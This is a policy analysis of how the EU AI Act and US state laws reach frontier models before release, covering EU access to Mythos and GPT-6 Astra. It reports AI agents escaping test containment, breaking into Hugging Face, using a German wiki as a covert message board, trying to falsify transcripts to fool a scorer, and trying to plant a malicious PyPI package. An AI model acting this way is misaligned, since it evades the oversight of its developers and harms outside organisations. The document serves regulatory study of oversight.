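EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly and in light of a law's purpose, which favours the Commission. But a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover can insist that the duty be clear from the law itself, and neither guidelines nor recitals are binding. The Commission's reading seems persuasive for a model being prepared for sale, but it is much weaker for one that nobody intends to sell, because the company will never become that model's provider by launching it.

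Under either reading of the law, the Commission can demand records from before the launch once a model is on the market, because the technical documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested it. The Commission gets the same information this way, but months later than if it could demand the records before release.

### Four cases

The two readings lead to different demands depending on where the model is. The table applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

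| The model is | If duties begin at market launch, the Commission can demand | If duties begin with pre-training, it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | Notification | Also the safety framework, interim test results, security measures and possibly access |
| Used only inside the company | Usually nothing beyond notification | Documents, answers and an evaluation |
| Offered to a few selected partners | Everything, if a partner receives it in the EU | Everything, including before the first partner receives it |
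| An unreleased successor | Everything, if it counts as the same model as the released one | Everything |

Suppose a company starts a 90-day training run on 1 March, expects to pass the threshold and plans to launch on 1 September. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it has signed the Code, its framework is due by 12 April, and the AI Office receives a copy within five business days. If the duties apply from pre-training, the Office can start asking questions in the spring. Otherwise the Office has to rely on the company's voluntary cooperation until September.

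Access to the model would be of limited use in April, because officials can learn little from an unfinished model about what the final one will be able to do. Questions about containment are more useful at that stage. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office's first requests for information already covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. An official can ask these questions of a company that already sells another model, but a newcomer with nothing on the market could deny being a provider.

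**A model used only inside the company.** A company that keeps a model for its own staff supplies it to nobody, so the literal reading excludes the model. The best argument against this reading is that internal use can still count as placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If a San Francisco developer's employees, including 60 people in its Dublin office, use an unreleased model as a coding agent, the agent is an AI system, and the Dublin staff's use arguably puts it into service in the EU.

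The recital has an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, therefore excludes these models from the exception. On this argument, the Commission could demand the same things for an internal model with systemic risk as for a public one.

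This argument depends on the recital, since no article says that building a model into an internal system places the model on the market. A paper among Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that the Act can apply once a company releases a system internally or someone uses its output in the EU, but acknowledges that the Act's application to general-purpose models remains uncertain. Even if the Act's rules for systems cover a coding agent, the company may have few duties, because the agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

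How the staff use the model also matters. Recital 97 excludes models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, while Article 3(63) omits "sole". If the Dublin office uses the agent to repair its billing software, that is ordinary business, and the company can hardly call it research. An official should therefore ask for a list of internal uses before arguing about definitions.

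**A model offered to selected partners.** This is the clearest of the four cases. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, and calling a release a "preview" does not change its legal effect. If one European bank received a model under a restricted programme, the provider would have placed it on the EU market, and the Commission could request the Model Report or begin an evaluation before general release.

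The claim can still fail because of where the model is supplied or used. A provider that supplies only American companies has not supplied the EU market, unless those companies use the model in Europe with the provider's agreement. The contracts and the countries of use should settle the matter. A laboratory that tests the model for the provider is a more doubtful case, because it performs a service and is not really a customer.

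Whether the law reaches an unreleased successor to a released model depends on whether both come from the same large pre-training run, since the Commission then treats them as one model. If a company sells version 1 in April and by June has a more capable version 2, made by further training from the same base, version 2 is a new version of a model already on the market. The exclusion for activity before marketing no longer applies, and the Commission could demand version 2's test results or access to it.

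If version 2 comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model and the dispute over timing arises again. The product name does not show whether the run is new, since a company can give an old base a new number or replace the base and keep the number. Regulators making a request about a successor should therefore first ask which pre-training run it came from.

Providers could object that the Act does not define a model this way. But they may be reluctant to, because the definition spares them from documenting every update as a separate model.

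### The dispute over the break-in at Hugging Face

Küsters, of the think tank CEP, argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (August 2026) that the break-in probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. Küsters considers this gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before launch.

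This overlooks the second model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties for it. According to METR, only about 35 of the 700 attacking agents ran on Sol. Still, Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is marketed and does not mention later tests of a model already on sale. Switching off Sol's cyber filters did not make it a different model under the guidelines.

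The research model might also be covered if it shared a pre-training run with Sol or another released model. The Commission can ask OpenAI whether it did, and the answer could matter more than the argument over what counts as testing.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the disagreement on 14 October. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape from a test counts as the company putting it into service.

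A Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act while a model is being tested. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, the official said, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official said this had happened at Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

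This differs from what the Commission said in September. If the duties begin with pre-training, they apply whether or not anything escapes. The two statements are compatible only if the official was describing when the Commission chooses to enforce the law, not when the law applies. The escape test has little support in the legal text. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a model is marketed or put into service, and an agent that escapes does neither on its developer's behalf. The comparison with a virus supports the September position, since biosafety rules apply inside a laboratory before anything leaks.

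The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3(57) defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission would struggle to apply this limit to OpenAI's test, because OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated. The argument would be somewhat stronger for a test with deliberate internet access. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test after finding information online and guessing credentials, according to Soares. But Google would say that it never intended the model to attack those companies.

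Another theory avoids these difficulties. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory has a better basis in the text than the escape test because Article 55 mentions risks from development. It also does not require a "serious incident", which may be hard to prove here, since the OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), records no theft of customer data.

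The actions of the Commission and OpenAI give some evidence of how each sees the law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. OpenAI also filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had used to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on a further escape in May involving the software repository RubyGems, so it evidently considers at least some test incidents reportable. OpenAI's filings are weaker evidence of its view, because a careful company may report an incident without accepting that it had to.

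Even if the Act covered the break-in, a fine would be open to challenge because the attack came three weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, and companies often invoke this principle against large regulatory fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's risk assessment or security was still inadequate after 2 August.

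### Can the Commission evaluate models before release?

When the enforcement powers took effect, Stan wrote that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". This is probably true of an unreleased version of a model already on the EU market. For a new model, the claim depends on the Commission's view that duties begin with pre-training. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model its developer is still testing. Gori describes the AI Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a product reaches the market.

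The statement does not mean that the Commission approves models. A provider does not need permission to launch a model, and under the Code it can deliver its Model Report on the day of release. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs, but when he described the power to restrict or recall models, he referred to those "placed on the EU market".

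That limit matters most after an internal incident. The Commission cannot recall a model that nobody outside the company has. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also say they have shut down the model and moved to another. For example, an evaluation that began in September could not have examined OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI had already deactivated it by the time METR investigated. Quickly requesting that the provider preserve the weights and logs would be more useful than a slower demand for access, though the Commission would still need a legal basis for the request.

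Voluntary access avoids these problems because a company can show an authority any model at any stage. For now, agreement with the developer is therefore the most dependable way for an authority to see a model before release.

### Proposed remedies

The quickest remedy is guidance from the European Commission, which promised in its Digital Omnibus proposal to work "with priority" on guidance about the research exemptions. The Commission mainly had fields such as medicines and medical devices in mind, but it could use the same guidance to explain when an internal agent stops being research. Companies would then know what to expect, although a court could still disagree with the Commission.

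Küsters proposes using the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from tests before launch. The proposal follows the example of aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. A revised Code could arrive fairly soon, but it would bind only companies that sign it. Pandit suggests that regulators should also specify which safeguards they may require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its provider solves a safety problem.

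Only an amended Act would settle the question for everyone. Legislators could state that the duties on systemic risk begin with pre-training, or that internal use counts as placing on the market for models above the threshold. The Commission has shown little interest in doing so. Virkkunen said in June that the Act did not need updating for AI agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). In September, after the break-in, a spokesperson still said that the EU had "everything in place". OpenAI's lawyers could also cite a proposal to amend the Act as a sign that the current text does not cover testing.

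The main objection to rules for internal research is that they would burden work that harms no one. A biologist should not need a lawyer before fine-tuning a small model, for example. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) describes how researchers already have to work out whether they are dealing with a regulated system or model and whether they count as its provider, using definitions that do not match the language of their field.

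A rule limited to models above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt almost all academic work, because a university with 100 chips of the kind used in the earlier calculations would need about eight years to reach that threshold.

The objection is stronger inside the large companies. OpenAI's test in July involved tens of thousands of agents, and companies run many such tests without incident. If each one required paperwork, the AI Office could not read it all. Legal exposure might also discourage companies from testing models with their filters off. They might search old transcripts less thoroughly because finding an escape could lead to a fine. Anthropic found its earlier escapes by looking for them.

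A narrower rule could avoid most of these drawbacks. It would apply only to models above the compute threshold and require basic containment and live monitoring for tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would have to file a report once a model reached a computer they had no permission to use, but not for research that stayed contained. To encourage companies to keep looking for incidents, the law could reduce fines for those they find and disclose themselves.

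## How the EU sought access and information in 2026

In 2026 EU officials tested frontier models only with the developers' consent. They spent about five months seeking access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's series of models with unusual hacking ability, and for most of that time the Commission had no power to demand it. After the Commission gained enforcement powers in August, it used them to ask questions, first about security and copyright and later about agents that had escaped from tests.

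### Anthropic restricts Mythos

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, under Project Glasswing. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The programme was meant to help organisations secure critical software before similar models became widely available, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Most of the first partners were American, though the UK's AISI also tested the model.

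Anthropic justified the limits on the grounds that attackers could misuse the same ability. EU officials shared this concern but saw it as a reason for access, because European defenders would face the same attacks. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, noted in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan* that a major vulnerability can cost over €1 million on the grey market, while an advanced model can produce a working exploit in minutes or hours.

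The Commission could only ask for access to the model, because its enforcement powers would not begin until August. ENISA, the agency that wanted to test the model, has no enforcement powers under the AI Act.

In early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also describes a parliamentary hearing on 6 May where EU officials discussed Mythos. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, said that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Sioli expected other models to reach similar capabilities soon, which would "put pressure on our capacity to defend".

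Two other speakers were less worried about the lack of access. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using weaker models to repair their own software. Those models could not, however, show ENISA which flaws Mythos would find. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, wanted more attention to existing cybersecurity law, such as the NIS2 directive, which 21 of the 27 member states had put into national law. She had a point, since a hospital that hasn't installed last year's patches gains little from a list of new flaws.

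OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, saw an opportunity. In May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. The company also began contacting member states.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. The threat was weaker than it sounded because those powers are poorly suited to the defensive work ENISA had in mind.

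### The offer to ENISA

Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) expected the meetings on 28 May, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* gives the date as 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the first such offer to an EU body, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

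The two sides still had to agree on terms. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, reports that the talks turned to "secure access" on the European side. Anthropic had reason to insist on this, because anyone who broke into ENISA's account could use the model for attacks. According to a Financial Times report that heise summarises, the negotiators also discussed how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. This matters because whoever operates the model may be able to see its results, which could include unrepaired flaws in a ministry's software.

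Regnier said the Commission needed "a clear picture on the potential risks" and warned that a new wave of powerful models was coming. The Commission cited no legal power. An ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have active access.

### The American export order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kahn, 2026). Fable 5 is the version for the general public. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

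DW reports that the US government had identified potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse of the models. A similar concern had led the EU to seek access, but the order made no exception for friendly governments' cybersecurity agencies.

Constantin writes that the order cut ENISA off, while some early partners, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview. ENISA probably lost only the prospect of access, because it had no active access in early June and the Commission did not announce any tests until September.

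The AI Act could not have solved this problem, even if the Commission's powers had already taken effect. The American ban covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so Anthropic could not have met a European demand for access without violating the ban. The Commission could have threatened a fine or a recall, but a recall would have been pointless because nobody in Europe could use the model.

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick listed conditions Anthropic had accepted, including a commitment to look for security problems proactively. A small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access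 to Mythos 5 about a week before everyone else.

### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", as The New Indian Express reported.

The export order explains only a small part of the delay. It was in force for 18 of the 101 days between 1 June, when the offer became public, and 10 September. ENISA waited another 71 days after Anthropic restored access for its other customers. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) attributes the summer's negotiations to the question of how extensively ENISA would be allowed to use the model.

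Neither side has published the agreed terms, so it is unclear whether ENISA can switch off the model's filters, run the model on software that European hospitals use, or pass its findings to the AI Office and national authorities. If ENISA has only the version that other approved partners use, it can look for flaws in software but may learn little about how the model behaves without safeguards.

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the access to Article 55 of the AI Act, which is almost certainly wrong. Article 55 imposes duties on providers but does not entitle anyone to access a model, and a demand under Article 92 would have been a formal Commission decision. Regnier mentioned neither article. By then the Commission had held the power to demand access for 39 days, which may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but no public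 evidence shows that it did.

OpenAI was much quicker. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had already received the model when Regnier spoke a week later. OpenAI had been offering access since May, so the two sides had more time to agree on terms before the release. Even so, the comparison suggests that a provider can arrange access quickly if it wants to.

ENISA's access to Mythos did not cover the latest version. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, on 1 September, nine days before the Commission announced the tests, and reserved it for verified organisations. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and invited cybersecurity organisations to apply for it. Neither ENISA nor the Commission is known to have said whether the agency has since received either version.

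If Mythos 5.1 came from the same large pre-training run as Mythos 5, the Commission could treat both as one model and demand access to the newer version. It has not announced any attempt to do so.

No results of ENISA's tests were public by early December. An agency that finds unrepaired flaws should tell the software's makers before anyone else, so some silence is expected. But ENISA could publish how many flaws it found, or how Mythos 5 compares with Astra, without helping attackers. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether five months of effort made European networks safer.

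BDM notes that around the time ENISA got access, Anthropic disclosed that a badly configured test had let Mythos 5 reach the open internet. The model then tried to place a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download. The EU had sought access because people might misuse Mythos, but nobody had told the model to attack PyPI. By then the AI Office was questioning developers about how they secure their models.

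### The first formal requests

Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026, 22 days after the Commission's powers began. Euractiv wrote on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, and Cornelißen also places the requests at the end of August.

The requests covered two subjects. The first was the safety and security of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, and the buildings and computers that hold them, so that neither people nor AI could steal a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

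These questions closely follow the Code of Practice, which has commitments on all these subjects. They were about general compliance, and Virkkunen did not link them to a particular incident. This is a reasonable way for an authority with new powers to start, because officials can learn which companies have working procedures and compare later answers with these.

The second set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. The Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Cornelißen gives the figure for all the requests, but Euractiv, drawing on an interview with Virkkunen, gives it for the copyright requests. The number of companies that received security questions is not public but was probably much smaller, since only providers of models with systemic risk received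 additional questions about Article 55.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but it can be fined for not answering only after a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar process here, in which the Commission sends a second request to a company that does not reply and can fine it after that. Article 101 of the AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, so the Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires.

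### Did OpenAI and Anthropic receive the first requests?

It is unclear which companies received formal requests. In August, Virkkunen said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them, but that others had not because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Euractiv asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they were among the recipients, and neither immediately answered. Cornelißen said in September that the requests had gone mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission said that it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had received a formal request.

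The Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October, according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report from 14 October, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, and the Office sent formal requests after finding the documents insufficient.

The Commission most likely left OpenAI and Anthropic out in August and sent them requests in September or early October. But according to Constantin, Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which would be an odd description if neither company had received one. The topics Virkkunen listed in October were also nearly the same as in August.

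If the two companies received their first formal questions in October, the AI Office had its new powers for up to two months while still relying on documents that it then found inadequate.

### OpenAI's incident reports and the talk of recalls

OpenAI also gave the EU information through incident reports. By late August it had notified the EU of the break-in at Hugging Face. On 5 September it confirmed publicly that its agents had used the DseWiki, a wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen recounts that two days later the Commission told Reuters it had received an incident report about this too.

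Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it, so without the report's date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was late. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take, which sounds like mild criticism of OpenAI's report.

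On 11 September, researchers published details of the May attack on RubyGems, which OpenAI had not reported to the EU. When journalists asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents the same day, he replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He then listed the Commission's powers, including a recall in extreme cases.

The remark was a warning and had no legal effect. The Commission did not open proceedings against OpenAI that day or name a model it might recall.

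### Further questions in October and November

On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, models that are harder to monitor, and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen addressed the panel and described the requests for information. No qualified alert from the panel has become public, so the meeting seems to have provided advice rather than formally triggered an investigation.

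The Commission's concern had clearly shifted by then. Officials had wanted access to Mythos because attackers might use such a model, but the October requests came after agents had acted outside their developers' instructions in the break-in at Hugging Face and in the intrusions by Anthropic's models into three outside organisations. News reports said the Commission was investigating both companies, which is accurate in the everyday sense. However, the Commission can request information without opening proceedings that could lead to a fine, and it has not announced any such proceedings.

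In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more. Uuk, summarising a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, lists four subjects:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These questions are more useful than the August ones because the answers could provide the evidence the Commission would need in a legal case. A count of incidents could show whether a model tends to break out of tests or did so only once, and a systemic risk is easier to establish from a pattern. The effects in the EU are relevant to whether the impact on the EU market is significant.

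The question about changed practices is especially useful because a fine for safeguards still inadequate in November would be easier to defend in court than a fine for the July break-in.

The question about monitoring concerns a danger that has not yet caused a known incident in the EU. The tests of GPT-6 Astra gave reason to fear that developers can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. If they cannot, companies will miss more of their own incidents, and their incident counts will be less reliable.

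Uuk does not say whether the November questions were formal requests under Article 91, which would affect the penalties for a misleading answer. Stanciuc reported that the Commission was assessing replies from both companies, so both have answered at least some of its questions. Neither the replies nor the Commission's view of them is public.

### What came by consent and what by law

| What the EU obtained | Basis | Time taken |
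|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 for ENISA | Consent | About three months after the model's release in June, and five months after the EU began asking for Mythos |
| GPT-6 Astra for ENISA | Consent | At most a week after release |
| First documents on the incidents, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Consent | Unknown; the AI Office found them insufficient |
| OpenAI's reports on Hugging Face and the DseWiki | Incident reporting under the AI Act | Unknown |
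| Information on security and copyright from other providers | Formal requests | Requests sent 22 days after the powers began |
| Information on the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal requests, then further questions | First reported 88 days after the Hugging Face attack ended |

All known access to models has been voluntary, and the EU has so far used the law to obtain only documents and answers. By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order under Article 93 and no fine. It may have started an evaluation confidentially, but a fine against a company as prominent as OpenAI would be hard to keep secret.

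The regulation on evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, so the Commission could not blame missing procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

For Mythos, getting access by consent was probably faster than a formal evaluation, even after August. An evaluation that began with a request for documents, like the sample case described earlier, would take about four months. If the Commission had started one on 2 August, it would have had results in early December, whereas ENISA was testing by 10 September. But a formal decision would have specified the versions, the computing capacity and the use of filters, and the Commission could have punished a refusal. ENISA had to negotiate each of these points, and outsiders don't know how well it did.

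Relying on the companies' consent worked less well for the incidents. The companies decided which documents to hand over, and the AI Office found the documents inadequate and had to ask again. Evidence may also have been lost during the delay, since the AI Office could at least have used an early formal request to ask what records OpenAI still held on its deactivated research model.

### Critics and the Commission's defence

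Officials in the AI Office were among the earliest critics. In April, they thought the Office had too few staff and too little authority within the Commission to respond to a major crisis, according to a Politico report that LaCasse cites.

The open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, went further. The three policy organisations behind it, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that 2026 had brought a "seismic shift" in systemic risk, citing Mythos's hacking abilities and incidents in which AI systems had attacked European computers. Uuk reports that they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

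Virkkunen responded to such criticism on 9 October by describing the AI Act as adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In Dublin five days later, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. The Commission can also point out that it sent its first requests within about three weeks and asked more specific questions as it learned more.

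This defence is partly convincing. Four months is a short time for an enforcement case, and the Commission has to build one that survives in court. An early fine over the July break-in would have been a poor choice because the Commission gained its powers to fine only after the break-in, and it is disputed whether the Act covers internal testing. A recall would have been hard to justify without an evaluation.

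But the critics are right about evaluations. The Commission can evaluate a model in the strictest class to investigate a systemic risk, without waiting for inadequate answers first. GPT-6 Astra was on the market, OpenAI itself had placed it in its highest category for cyber risk, and AISI had been unable to finish testing it as an agent. Evaluating Astra would have raised few of the legal difficulties raised by the research model, and the results would have been useful even if OpenAI had broken no rule.

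The most plausible reason for holding back is a shortage of staff. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen put the AI Office's safety unit at over 40 people. A unit of that size would have had little time for an evaluation while it was reading safety reports, following several incidents, and questioning more than 30 companies about copyright or helping colleagues do so. If staffing is the reason, Virkkunen could be right that the law is adequate even though the authority that enforces it is too small. In that case, the open letter's demand that the EU build the capacity to verify providers' claims is more urgent than its demand for fines.

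## How other governments define the danger and obtain access

The EU has a legal right to examine frontier models, though by December 2026 its officials had tested them only with the developers' consent. Three American states have passed laws that define the danger in exact numbers, but none of these laws lets an official demand a model for testing. The US federal government and the UK both have bodies that test models without a legal definition of the danger, and these bodies need the developer's agreement unless the weights are public.

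Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Regime | Legal term | Model threshold | Harm threshold | Does internal use count? | Can an authority demand the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can designate others | No number | Disputed | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Above 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | No |
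| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | No |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | No, but a private auditor sees internal material from 2028 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | None | None | Only if the developer shares the model | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | None | None | Only if the developer shares the model | No |

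### "Catastrophic risk" in the American states

A catastrophic risk, as the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold in the table. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
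- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition omits discrimination and election interference, although the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to consider both. Its condition about human oversight, which the EU's definition lacks, creates a less obvious gap. If a criminal gang used a model to attack a power grid and approved each step, a developer could argue that the attack did not count, even if it cost $5 billion, because people had supervised it.

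California's law does not require a danger to be specific to the most capable models, but it excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same chemistry, but not a rival's chatbot. This test is easier to apply than the EU's comparison between stronger and weaker models.

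The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition in nearly the same words. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that these two states and California have created a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models there as well as everywhere else. This is convincing, but it means any gap in California's definitions is now close to a national one.

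The laws differ more in their procedures. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred. New York and California require safety frameworks that cover the same subjects, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless calls the required frameworks identical.

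US state penalties are small compared with the AI Act's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one penalty is always less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine is at least 3%. New York raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations, as did the version of the Illinois bill that the state's Senate passed.

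### What the states learn about internal models

The state laws are clearer than the AI Act about models that a company never sells. They cover risks from a model's development, storage and use, and anyone who starts training a model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. A large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If OpenAI's research model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, having no plans to release it would not exempt the company from this duty.

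But California receives a summary written by the developer, and the law gives the office no power to demand the full assessment or run its own test. The developer may also switch to another "reasonable schedule" just by informing the office in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation, for instance on what a developer learned after an incident. This power concerns information, so the office would struggle to use it to get access to the model itself.

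Illinois comes closest to requiring an inspection. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency rules and its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The law does not specify whether "materials" include the running model. An auditor could argue that they do if the developer promises in its framework that a safeguard works, since checking this requires testing the safeguard. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

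### Why the break-in at Hugging Face did not count

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the omission a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

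The reason is mostly the definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

Another category, which could arguably apply, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their transcripts during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the scorer they were trying to fool did not exist, and the state would still have to show that their behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

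California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In an American civil case, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, so the lawsuit may give California more of OpenAI's internal records than SB 53 would.

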